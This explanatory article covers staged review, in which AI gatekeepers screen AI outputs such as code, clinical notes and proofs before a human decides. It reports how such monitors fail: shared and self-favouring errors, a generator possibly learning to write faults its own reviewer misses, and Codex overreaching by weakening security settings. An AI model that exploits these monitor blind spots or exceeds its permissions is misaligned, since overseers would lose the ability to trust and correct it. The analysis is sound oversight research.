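# Filtering AI outputs before they reach the final human decision-maker

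## What is staged review, and why screen AI outputs before a person judges them?

Staged review means checking an AI output in at least two steps, with a person making the last decision. An AI system, the generator, produces an output, such as code or a draft letter. A gatekeeper, usually another model and sometimes a human specialist, examines it first. Whatever the gatekeeper lets through goes to the final judge, the person who accepts, changes or rejects it. Software developers already work this way with AI-written code. Staged review could also be used wherever people sign off on AI text, such as AI-drafted messages to patients or AI-written Community Notes, the corrections that appear beneath misleading posts on the social network X. A filter that stops a chatbot's harmful replies from reaching the public is not staged review, because no person decides anything after it.

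### One code change from start to finish

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a model that writes and tests software on its own. When it finishes a task, it opens a pull request, a proposed change to a shared body of code (the repository) that stays separate until someone merges it. Before a developer decides whether to merge the change, Codex examines it again as a reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works inside OpenAI. The reviewer can search the whole repository and run code, whereas most earlier tools had access to little beyond the changed lines. In OpenAI's tests, this wider access let a GPT-5 reviewer catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. The reviewer comments on any faults it finds, and the developer reads the change alongside any comments. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) said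 that 100% of internal pull requests go through this step.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely, so nearly two thirds reach the developer without comments. Of those comments, 46% lead to a change in the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These two percentages are only a rough measure of the comments' quality, because a developer may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. It can also take a long time to tell whether a comment is correct. More than once, Trębacz thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found only after an hour of investigation that it was right.

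The percentages also leave out whatever the reviewer missed. OpenAI ran a separate test for this, but it could include only bugs that people had already identified. On that test the reviewer found more of the bugs in human-written code than in code by Codex. Because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, it may miss the same error both times, and it could also learn to write code with errors that its own checks don't catch. Trębacz and colleagues look for signs of these problems by comparing how often the reviewer raises useful points on human-written code and on Codex's code. They judge it similarly effective on both so far, but concede that the comparison is only a proxy.

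An unmarked pull request means less than a developer might suppose. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some catches in exchange for fewer false alarms, on the ground that developers will bypass a noisy tool. They want comments that score high on this quantity:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

As an invented example, suppose a suspected bug would take 60 minutes to repair later and takes 10 minutes to check now, and a false alarm distracts the developer for another 5 minutes. If the suspicion has an 80% chance of being right, the comment saves an average of 0.8 × 60 − 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 37 minutes. At a 10% chance, the result is 6 − 10 − 4.5 = −8.5 minutes, so a reviewer that follows the rule leaves the comment out. The developer then sees a clean review, even though the code has a 10% chance of containing that bug. OpenAI makes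 the opposite choice for the automated checks it uses in training, where no developer has to read the alarms, and accepts more false alarms to catch more problems.

In *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, Srikanth (2026) reports that weekly pull requests at OpenAI more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and July 2026, but still calls the AI "an additional reviewer" alongside tests and required approvals. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes an OpenAI team's product of about a million lines, all written by Codex, where people may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents often merge their own work. When no person makes the final decision, the process is automated review rather than staged review.

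### Flaw rate, catch rate, false rejection and automation bias

Suppose an AI writes 100 code changes and 20 of them contain a bug that matters. The flaw rate, which is the share of outputs with an error that matters, is 20%. If the gatekeeper marks 15 of the 20 bad changes, its catch rate is 75%. (Medical researchers call this sensitivity, and machine-learning researchers call it recall.) If it also marks 8 of the 80 sound changes, those are 8 false rejections. Stopping every marked change would leave 77 for the developer, 5 of them flawed. Those 5 are the remaining flaws, and the flaw rate after screening is about 6.5%.

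A gatekeeper's catch rate depends on the setting and the information it has. Srikanth reported a test on known breaches of a repository's own conventions, such as renaming a notification that another product listens for. After that change, the code still runs, but the other product stops receiving the message. Codex found 58.3% of the problems it was required to find without written guidance, and 98% once the repository contained rules describing them.

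Automation bias is a person's tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, a developer might see a test fail but merge the change anyway, assuming the test is broken because the AI review found no problems. A gatekeeper's catch rate, however high, doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Five things a gatekeeper can do

When a gatekeeper blocks an output, it stops the output for good, and no person decides on it. When it withholds an output, the final judge still decides the case but doesn't see the output. For example, a doctor reads a scan without seeing the AI's unreliable reading of it. Flagging shows the output with suspected errors marked, as Codex's comments do. A gatekeeper can also send an output back to the generator for repair. On Lopopolo's team, Codex revises its work in a loop until every AI reviewer approves it.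 Routing uses a score, such as the AI's confidence, to decide which cases a person judges at all.

These actions leave the final judge in quite different positions.

| Action | What the final judge sees | What the final judge knows |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Nothing | At most, from a log, that the gatekeeper stopped something |
| Withhold | The case, without the AI output | That no AI advice is available, and perhaps why |
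| Flag | The output and the objection to it | Where the gatekeeper found fault, though not whether it was right |
| Send back for repair | The repaired version | Often nothing about the earlier version or what was wrong with it |
| Route | Only the selected cases | Little or nothing about the cases that went through without a person |

One system can combine several of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies commands Codex asks to run outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can act freely. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval, and the reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7. Each denial comes with reasons. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other 3.

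A user who would have faced 720 requests therefore faced 3, but any harmful commands among the 713 never reached a person. In artificial test cases, the reviewing agent denied 99.3% of commands planted by an attacker, but only 90.3% of those in which Codex overreached on its own, for example by weakening a security setting.

### Why the final judge is often less expert than the task demands

The simplest reason to screen AI outputs before a person judges them is their volume. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They expect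 the quantity of code to overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes code that experts could not understand.

Public code shows a similar pattern. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 61% received no review. Of those that did, 59% had only AI reviewers, 10% had only human reviewers and 31% had both. The kind of project may partly explain the missing reviews. In repositories that also had human-written pull requests, 29% of the AI-written ones went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. The clearer difference in those repositories was in who did the reviewing, with only human reviewers on 8% of the reviewed AI-written pull requests and 25% of the reviewed human-written ones.

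Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expressed the limit as V × L ≤ C. The number of outputs (V) times the reviewer time each one needs (L) cannot exceed the reviewer time available (C). If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays flat, doubling capacity delays the overload by only 2.6 years, and a gatekeeper that halves the time per item gives the same delay. Naito did not fit the model to data and meant it for fields where anyone may submit, such as patent applications and peer review. He also rejected the answer that AI can verify AI, because an AI checker makes errors too, and a person who approves an output based only on its result certifies something that nobody has reviewed. This is a strong argument against blind approval, but a weaker one against systems where the operator has measured the gatekeeper's catch rate and the person still examines what comes through.

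Another reason to screen outputs first is that specialists' time is expensive. Lopopolo called human time and attention the "one truly scarce resource" of a team that began with three engineers and merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written code, 9% of respondents used AI tools to do a preliminary or second review or to sort incoming work, so that people could concentrate on design, architecture and risk.

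Even a skilled judge may lack the knowledge to assess a particular output. The very experienced engineers Trębacz's team hired to grade the AI's review comments found it hard to say which were correct when the code was not their own. Users of coding agents also approve commands they do not fully understand, which Trębacz and colleagues blamed on lack of expertise, fatigue or both. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argued in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, that supervision gets harder as a system becomes more capable than its overseer, especially when the system works at machine speed and scale. They therefore plan to use AI to help oversee sufficiently powerful systems.

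In some fields the law will require a person to oversee AI, however scarce expertise is. The European Union's AI Act classes many systems used in hiring, education and credit scoring as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. *Article 26*, in the Commission's text, adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training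 and authority", but it doesn't specify how much competence is necessary.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers the examples above, and at 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I. Article 14 does not mention an AI gatekeeper, so it neither requires nor forbids one. But overseers can override only the outputs they see, so a gatekeeper that blocks or routes outputs narrows that power in practice.

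Other decisions go to a non-expert because they depend on values. A patient may know far less than the doctor about a drug and still be the right person to decide whether its benefit is worth the side effects. Values play a smaller part in code review, but whether a small fault is worth fixing still depends on what the program is for, which is partly why Trębacz and colleagues let each project set its own guidelines for the reviewer. A gatekeeper can check the facts behind such a choice, but if it drops options it rates as poor, it makes part of the choice itself.

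### A change in the outputs and a change in the judge

The final judge may not check the 77 remaining code changes exactly as he or she would have checked the original 100, although calculations based on catch rates depend on that assumption. Trębacz observed developers at OpenAI starting to rely on the AI reviewer's approval as if it showed that code was safe to deploy. Her team also saw fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, which is encouraging, but they published no figures.

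Showing AI outputs to a judge can also give them more to check. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024 in which some code reviewers saw AI-generated patches for the problems they had pointed out. Their reviews took longer because they felt responsible for checking the patches as well. The slowdown disappeared when the team collapsed the patches in the reviewers' view.

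A gatekeeper changes which outputs reach the final judge, and it may also change how carefully that person looks at them. Whether staged review improves the final decision depends on both effects, but a gatekeeper's own test scores measure only the first.

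## How much can screening improve the final decision?

Three catch rates determine whether screening lowers the number of flaws that the final judge accepts. Let q be the flaw rate, s the gatekeeper's catch rate, and h the judge's catch rate when nobody has screened the outputs. A judge working alone misses a share 1 − h of the flaws, so the flawed outputs that he or she accepts, as a share of all outputs, come to

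q(1 − h)

If a gatekeeper first stops a share s of the flawed outputs, q(1 − s) remain. Write h′ for the judge's catch rate on these remaining flaws. Accepted flaws are now

q(1 − s)(1 − h′)

Screening lowers the number of accepted flaws only if (1 − s)(1 − h′) is smaller than 1 − h, which rearranges to

h′ > (h − s)/(1 − s)

The judge's catch rate has to stay above the same break-even value whether the generator is wrong once in ten times or once in a thousand, because the flaw rate cancels out of the break-even calculation.

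### A worked example with 1,000 outputs

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 letters and 100 of them contain an error that matters (q = 10%). A judge who catches 70% of flaws accepts 30 flawed letters. A gatekeeper that catches 40% of the flaws and rejects 5% of the sound letters stops 40 flawed letters and 45 of the 900 sound ones, so the judge receives 915 letters, 60 of them flawed. The break-even value, the share of those 60 flaws the judge must catch to still accept only 30 flawed letters, is (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 50%.

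| Judge's catch rate after screening (h′) | Flaws the judge catches | Flaws the judge accepts | Compared with no screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42 | 18 | 12 fewer |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | No change |
| 40% | 24 | 36 | 6 more |

At 50%, the operator is slightly worse off than before. The judge accepts the same 30 flawed letters but no longer sees the 45 sound ones. If the judge accepts every sound letter that arrives, the share of accepted letters that are flawed rises from 3.2% to 3.4%. The benefit is 85 fewer letters to read.

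A gatekeeper that catches at least as large a share of flaws as the judge does (s ≥ h) cannot raise the number of accepted flaws, because it lets through no more flaws than the judge would have accepted alone. With a catch rate of 80%, for example, 20 of 100 flawed letters remain. A judge who approved all of them unread would accept 20 flaws, compared with 30 for a careful judge working alone. This weakens Naito's case against blind approval, at least where someone has measured the catch rates. But the calculation counts every flaw equally, and 20 dangerous errors may be worse than 30 trivial ones.

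The guarantee also requires the gatekeeper to stop the outputs it objects to. If it only flags them, as Codex does with its review comments, the judge may overrule a correct flag. Let r be the share of correctly flagged flaws that the judge then rejects or repairs. Accepted flaws become

q[s(1 − r) + (1 − s)(1 − h′)]

With r at 80%, the judge accepts 8 of the 40 flagged flaws. Even if h′ stays at 70%, the judge accepts 26 flaws in total instead of 18, and the break-even value of h′ rises from 50% to about 63%. One advantage of flagging is that the 45 sound letters are not lost unless the judge believes the false alarms.

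### Harder remaining flaws

The judge's catch rate can fall even if he or she works exactly as carefully as before, because the gatekeeper may have removed the easy flaws. Let b be the share of all flaws that both the gatekeeper and the judge would catch. After screening, a judge who has not changed catches h − b out of the 1 − s that remain, so

h′ = (h − b)/(1 − s)

In the example, the gatekeeper stops 40 flawed letters. If the judge would have caught 28 of those anyway, the usual 70%, then h′ stays at 70%. If the judge would have caught all 40, the judge catches only 30 of the remaining 60, and h′ falls to 50%, the break-even value. The same 30 flawed letters get past the judge as before, because the gatekeeper stops none that the judge would have missed, and any loss of effort by the judge makes the result worse than having no gatekeeper. At the other extreme, the gatekeeper's 40 catches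 could include all 30 flawed letters that the judge would have missed. Then h′ is 100%, and the judge accepts no flawed letters.

If the judge is equally careful, screening helps only by catching flaws the judge would have missed. The gatekeeper's catch rate is therefore a poor measure of its value. Finding 15 flaws that the judge would miss does more good than finding 40 that the judge would catch anyway.

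Software engineers met the same problem with successive rounds of testing. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) defines a fault's difficulty for a given method as the probability that the method misses it. The chance that two methods both miss a randomly chosen fault is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their difficulties. The covariance is positive when faults that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It can't be negative when the same method is used twice, since a fault missed once is probably a hard one. If it is negative for two different methods, they do better together than independent checks would.

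In one experiment, students looked for 16 planted faults in two simulated railway-signalling programs. Twenty-seven students read the code and missed 42.6% of the faults on average, while 36 tested the programs and missed 48.3%. Two rounds of reading would miss 24.4% of the faults, compared with about 18% if the rounds were independent. One round of reading and one of testing would miss 18.9%, slightly better than the 20.6% expected under independence. For one fault, 94% of the testers missed it but only 15% of the readers did.

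These figures convert directly into h′. After a first reader has checked a program, a second reader's catch rate drops from 57% to about 43%, while a tester's rises from 52% to about 56%. Littlewood and colleagues calculated these combinations from the separate results because no student checked a program after someone else had. The changes therefore reflect only how hard the faults are to find.

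AI reviewers tend to miss the same things. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 language models approve or reject items in fact-checking, mathematics, code review and a test of common misconceptions. They estimated the correlation between the models' errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. It averaged about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families. For repeated runs of a single model, the median was 1.00, and a majority vote among three runs hardly improved on one. In their theoretical model, such shared errors weaken the protection from requiring several reviewers to approve in turn. Adding a second AI gatekeeper may therefore remove far fewer flaws than its catch rate suggests. However, Li and Hai compared models only with each other, and h′ depends on how much the gatekeeper's errors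 overlap with the human judge's.

### Reduced effort

If the flaws that get past the gatekeeper are harder to catch, h′ can fall to the break-even value but not below it, because the judge would have caught, at most, all the flaws the gatekeeper stops. If accepted flaws rise after a gatekeeper starts stopping outputs, the judge must be checking differently. Both causes can operate at once. In the example, suppose the judge would have caught 34 of the gatekeeper's 40 flaws. The harder mix alone lowers h′ from 70% to 60%, and 24 flaws are accepted. If the judge also starts skimming and h′ falls to 50%, the total returns to 30. A gatekeeper that catches the kinds of flaw the judge tends to miss helps with the harder mix, but it doesn't make the judge check more carefully.

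Checking less need not be laziness. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, modelled a checker who weighs the minutes spent checking against the cost of letting an error through. If a flaw is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. An accepted flaw costs c minutes to deal with later, and a flaw found now costs R minutes to repair. The checking time that minimises the total is

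V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

When the true flaw rate q is below q†, checking isn't worth the effort. When q is above q†, a checker who knows q lets flaws through at the rate q†. Lowering q therefore makes checking faster but doesn't change the rate of accepted flaws, as long as q stays above q†.

Lijo's illustrative values are κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes, which put q† at about 0.85%. With these values, the judge of the 1,000 letters is more thorough than the one above. Without screening, this judge spends 12.3 minutes on each letter and accepts about 8.5 flaws. Screening lowers the flaw rate from 10% to 6.6% and leaves 915 letters. The judge then spends 10.2 minutes on each and accepts about 7.8 flaws. The gatekeeper therefore saves about 50 hours of checking but prevents less than one accepted flaw, so it helps an operator who wants to save time much more than one who wants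 fewer errors.

The result is much worse if the judge overestimates the gatekeeper. In the same model, a judge who thinks the number of remaining flaws is a quarter of what it really is accepts about 31 flawed letters, four times as many as a judge who estimates correctly. The finding that the rate of accepted flaws stays constant depends on the assumed search curve, but under any curve, a judge who underestimates the flaw rate spends no more time checking and lets through at least as many flaws as one who estimates it correctly.

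Lijo tried this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against company filings. A wrong figure appeared in 30% of the briefs. When the prompt gave this true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figure through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure, so it missed errors because it checked less, not because they were harder to catch. However, the reviewer was following costs written into its prompt, and people may respond differently.

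### What approval in series costs in sound outputs

The 45 lost letters are an instance of an old result in economics. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of arranging people who sometimes approve bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs the approval of one reviewer and then of another. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to another, and a single approval is enough. If each reviewer approves a project with probability p, and their errors are independent, the project's chances are

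hierarchy: p²; polyarchy: p(2 − p)

If two reviewers independently approve 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, a hierarchy, where both must approve, accepts 81% of the good projects and 9% of the bad. A polyarchy, where one approval is enough, accepts 99% of the good and 51% of the bad. A hierarchy always accepts fewer bad projects and loses more good ones than a polyarchy, as long as the reviewers keep the same standards. Staged review is a hierarchy when the gatekeeper blocks outputs.

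A hierarchy and a polyarchy treat a project differently only when the reviewers disagree about it, in which case the hierarchy rejects it and the polyarchy accepts it. Sah and Stiglitz therefore reduce the choice to whether disputed projects are worth accepting on average. If good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, the hierarchy does better when a reviewer is more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one. As the share of good projects grows, the polyarchy does relatively better. For AI outputs, this implies that a blocking gatekeeper with fixed error rates becomes harder to justify as the generator improves, because a growing share of the outputs the gatekeeper blocks are sound.

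If h′ stays at 70%, the gatekeeper prevents 12 accepted flaws and loses 45 sound letters. Ignoring the time it saves, the gatekeeper is worth using only if an accepted flaw does more than 3.75 times as much harm as a sound letter does good. If h′ falls to 60%, it prevents only 6 accepted flaws, and the required ratio doubles to 7.5. A bank writing to customers about their mortgages might easily meet that condition, while a shop drafting product descriptions might not. The loss is smaller if the generator can easily redraft a rejected letter.

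Reviewers may not keep the same standards when others are also checking. When Sah and Stiglitz let each reviewer choose how strict to be, those in a hierarchy were more lenient than those in a polyarchy, because the lower reviewer knows that someone will check again and the higher one knows that someone already has. In their model, this leniency maximises the organisation's profit. Like the shorter checks of Lijo's well-informed checker, it does harm only when it goes further than the screening justifies. It also means that a hierarchy no longer necessarily loses more good projects than a polyarchy.

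*Organizational structure as a determinant of performance* (Csaszar, 2012) tested a related model on more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds, and found that a fund's decision structure affected both its wrong purchases and its missed opportunities. More recently, *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) examined the selection of studies for medical reviews. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b first screened abstracts, then read the full text of the remaining articles. It kept 81% of the studies that human reviewers had selected. Without the abstract stage it kept 89%, but the reported scores imply that the share of its selections that were correct fell from about 73% to 62%. Running time also more than doubled, and the cost of converting articles to text rose from $37 to $303. Screening abstracts first therefore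 saved money and removed some irrelevant studies, but it also removed relevant ones that nobody examined again.

### Choosing a threshold when expert time is scarce

Many gatekeepers score each output, and the operator sets the threshold above which the gatekeeper rejects it. A lower threshold catches more flaws but also rejects more sound outputs. If the operator can quantify how bad each of these errors is, missing a flaw or rejecting a sound output, the best threshold follows from those values and from how common flaws are. Li and Hai found that choosing the number of required approvals this way, instead of using a simple majority, cut the average loss from their committees' errors by about 13%. The reduction was about 16% when they also accounted for shared errors.

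Sometimes nobody knows how much a wrongly rejected output would have been worth. An AI system may produce hundreds of attempts at an open mathematical problem, nearly all of them wrong, and discarding the one valid proof would defeat the purpose. Accuracy is a poor objective here because a gatekeeper that rejected everything would nearly always be right. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead aim to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid solutions rejected under a cap, such as 5%.

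They also derived how many solutions an expert must read for each valid one that reaches him or her. With f as the share of sound outputs that the gatekeeper rejects, the number is

1 + q(1 − s)/((1 − q)(1 − f))

About 10% of the letters are flawed, so screening lowers the average number read for each good letter only slightly, from 1.11 to 1.07. Screening can save much more reading when most outputs are bad. If 98% of attempted proofs are invalid, an expert without a gatekeeper reads an average of 50 attempts for each valid proof.

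Nie and colleagues built OSVerify to raise the catch rate under the cap. It separates finding possible errors from confirming them, on the idea that judging one specific objection is easier than judging an entire proof. A model reads the whole proof and then successively smaller parts of it, and lists anything that might be wrong. A validator, by default the same model with a different prompt, classifies each suspected error 16 times as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the largest number of "serious" verdicts that any single suspected error receives.

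Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with voting, in which the model judges the whole proof 16 times and the score is the share of votes to reject it. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b when limited to rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. The researchers chose this fairly weak model to imitate problems beyond a gatekeeper's ability.

| Test set | Invalid and valid proofs | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a specially trained validator |
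|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 58 and 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 163 and 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 59 and 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer invalid proofs to read than voting did, and 57% fewer with the trained validator. More votes on whole proofs did not close the gap. On the research problems, voting rejected about 36% of invalid proofs with either 16 or 64 votes. If 2% of attempts at such problems were valid, experts would read about 34 proofs for each valid one with voting and 23 with OSVerify.

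The rates in the table are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the test proofs. An operator has to set the threshold beforehand, and Nie and colleagues also showed how to do this with 100 other valid Putnam solutions. To be 90% confident of rejecting no more than 5% of valid proofs, they set the threshold so that at most one of the 100 scored above it. This limit is well below 5% because 100 examples give only a rough estimate of a small error rate. On the test proofs, OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting could not reject any solutions. Setting the threshold this way requires only examples of sound outputs, so an operator does not need to know the flaw rate or have a collection of typical flaws.

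Even with a cap on false rejections, a screening system still needs a definition of what counts as a flaw. Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after correction. A gatekeeper that blocked every paper with a mistake would have discarded 11 sound results, while flagging the mistakes or returning the papers for correction would have kept them.

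The objective also leaves out the expert's errors. Nie and colleagues count the proofs that an expert has to read and treat the expert's verdict as final, which amounts to setting h′ to 100%. The invalid proofs that pass are those in which the model could not confirm a serious error. If the expert also finds those errors hard to see, the expert may read fewer proofs without accepting fewer false ones.

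## Which flaws do AI gatekeepers miss, and which sound outputs do they reject?

An omission is hard for an AI gatekeeper to catch because every sentence in the output may be correct. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she is allergic to penicillin, but the AI scribe that turns the recorded consultation into a clinical note leaves this out. A gatekeeper that checks each statement in the note against the transcript will find support for all of them. To catch the missing allergy, it would have to check whether each fact in the transcript appears in the note.

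### Omissions in AI clinical notes

In three audits of AI-written notes, human reviewers found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether AI gatekeepers can find omissions. For each clinical consultation, they listed the facts established in the transcript and repaired a reference note until it contained them all. They then made flawed copies, 298 with one fact removed and 202 with one fact added or altered. They could not use clinicians' notes as the answer key because all 98 they audited differed from the transcript in at least one way that mattered.

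The study compared eight gatekeepers, covering every combination of three choices about how the model judged a note. The model checked only whether the note's statements had support, or also whether anything important was missing. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note once or eight times. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, the gatekeepers rated the flawed note below the same note without the flaw in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting a tie as half. When the flaw was an omission, the range was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

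In normal use, a gatekeeper judges one note at a time, without an error-free version of the same note for comparison. The table shows how three of the eight gatekeepers did at this, followed by two methods that Fox and colleagues propose as a remedy.

| Gatekeeper | Catch rate for notes with an omission | False rejections among clean notes |
|---|---|---|
| Checks support, yes or no, one judgement | 9.6% | 8.9% |
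| Checks support and completeness, yes or no, one judgement | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Checks support and completeness, score, eight judgements | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Lists the facts, then checks each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Lists and checks the facts within one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking the model to consider completeness made it flag many more notes, but it flagged clean notes almost as readily as flawed ones. An automatic search for better prompts produced no lasting gain. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised one gatekeeper's catch rate from 13.1% to 25.6% without increasing false rejections, though that gatekeeper was already flagging 12.1% of clean notes.

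Fox and colleagues think models miss omissions because the question "Is anything missing?" gives them no particular text to examine. They cite AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models saw an original document beside an edited one. The models found insertions easily but were much worse at finding deletions, and they improved when the researchers marked where text was missing. A gatekeeper can't use that fix, because placing the markers requires knowing what is missing.

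The proposed remedy replaces the open question with many closed ones. In the first version, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes doubtful facts and grades the rest by importance, and a third checks whether each one appears in the note. The gatekeeper flags the note if any critical fact is absent. In the second version, the model does all this itself from one long prompt, which works only if it has room to reason at length. The first version costs about $0.45 per note and the second about $0.05, but the first gives the final judge the missing fact, whereas the second gives only a score.

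About a third of the improvement comes from having the list, and the rest comes from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. The verdicts also have to stay separate until the final decision, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. In one test, with false rejections held at 2.1%, averaging the verdicts caught 7.6% of the flawed notes, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%.

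Most omissions still get through. In 57 notes, the fact was missing from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere, for example under another heading. The separate-step version caught none of these and the single prompt caught 4. Fact lists are also poor at exposing invented content, so the separate-step version needs an additional check that what the note says is supported. On 261 real notes from commercial scribes, the two versions flagged 52% and 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22% and 44% of the notes with no confirmed error. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single prompt caught 32% with 5% false rejections.

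These results also depend on the judge model. Most come from one family of GPT models, and a Gemini model did better with an ordinary completeness prompt, catching about 20% of omissions with at most 4% false rejections. Fox and colleagues run their own AI judge in production, so they have an interest in the subject, but that judge also did badly on omissions in their tests.

People may not make up for this weakness. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one AI explanation of a moral judgement and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of explanations with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step and 15.5% of sound explanations. AI models given the same task also did worst on omissions. If the same holds in staged review, the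 omissions that get past the gatekeeper are also unusually hard for the final judge to catch, and h′ falls for the reason given in the previous section. However, in a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians checking AI-drafted patient messages caught omissions about as often as other errors.

### Errors that models share

A gatekeeper can also miss a flaw because it would have made the same mistake. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with six small open-weight models that answered questions about medical images. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers when asked in a fresh session whether the answers were correct.

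To test whether that figure only meant that the models accept nearly everything, Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. They adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were, and found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. At the low end of that range, a model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 78% of its own.

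Gatekeepers still miss errors when the original answer is hidden from them. When the models answered the question again without seeing their first attempt, they repeated the original error, or something compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check, in which the model produces a rival answer, identifies a visible feature that would distinguish the two, and looks for that feature without seeing either answer. This check accepted wrong answers at a rate 14.6 percentage points lower than the best alternative that also hid the answer. However, self-checking is especially hard in this test because judging an answer about a scan takes nearly the same skill as giving one.

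A reviewer that uses the same model as the generator can still catch errors if it works under different conditions. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several such conditions. The reviewer may see several attempts that disagree, which shows it where to look. It can also focus only on one claim, look up evidence the generator never looked for, or follow a checklist that people wrote after earlier failures. Fox and colleagues' fact lists fit this account because they improved the catch rate without changing the model.

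Different models also share many of their errors, as Li and Hai's correlations showed. Other researchers have turned such correlations into the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the formula is

effective judges = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check labels for online shopping. The correlation between judges averaged 0.53 within a model family, 0.34 between families, and 0.36 over all pairs, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. At an average correlation ρ of 0.36, adding more judges could not raise that number above about 2.8, because the formula's limit is 1/ρ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or about 51, when independent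 errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A final judge who saw nine approvals on such an item would reasonably but wrongly trust them.

Choosing varied models helps only partly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. So although more accurate models make fewer errors, they may share a larger proportion of them.

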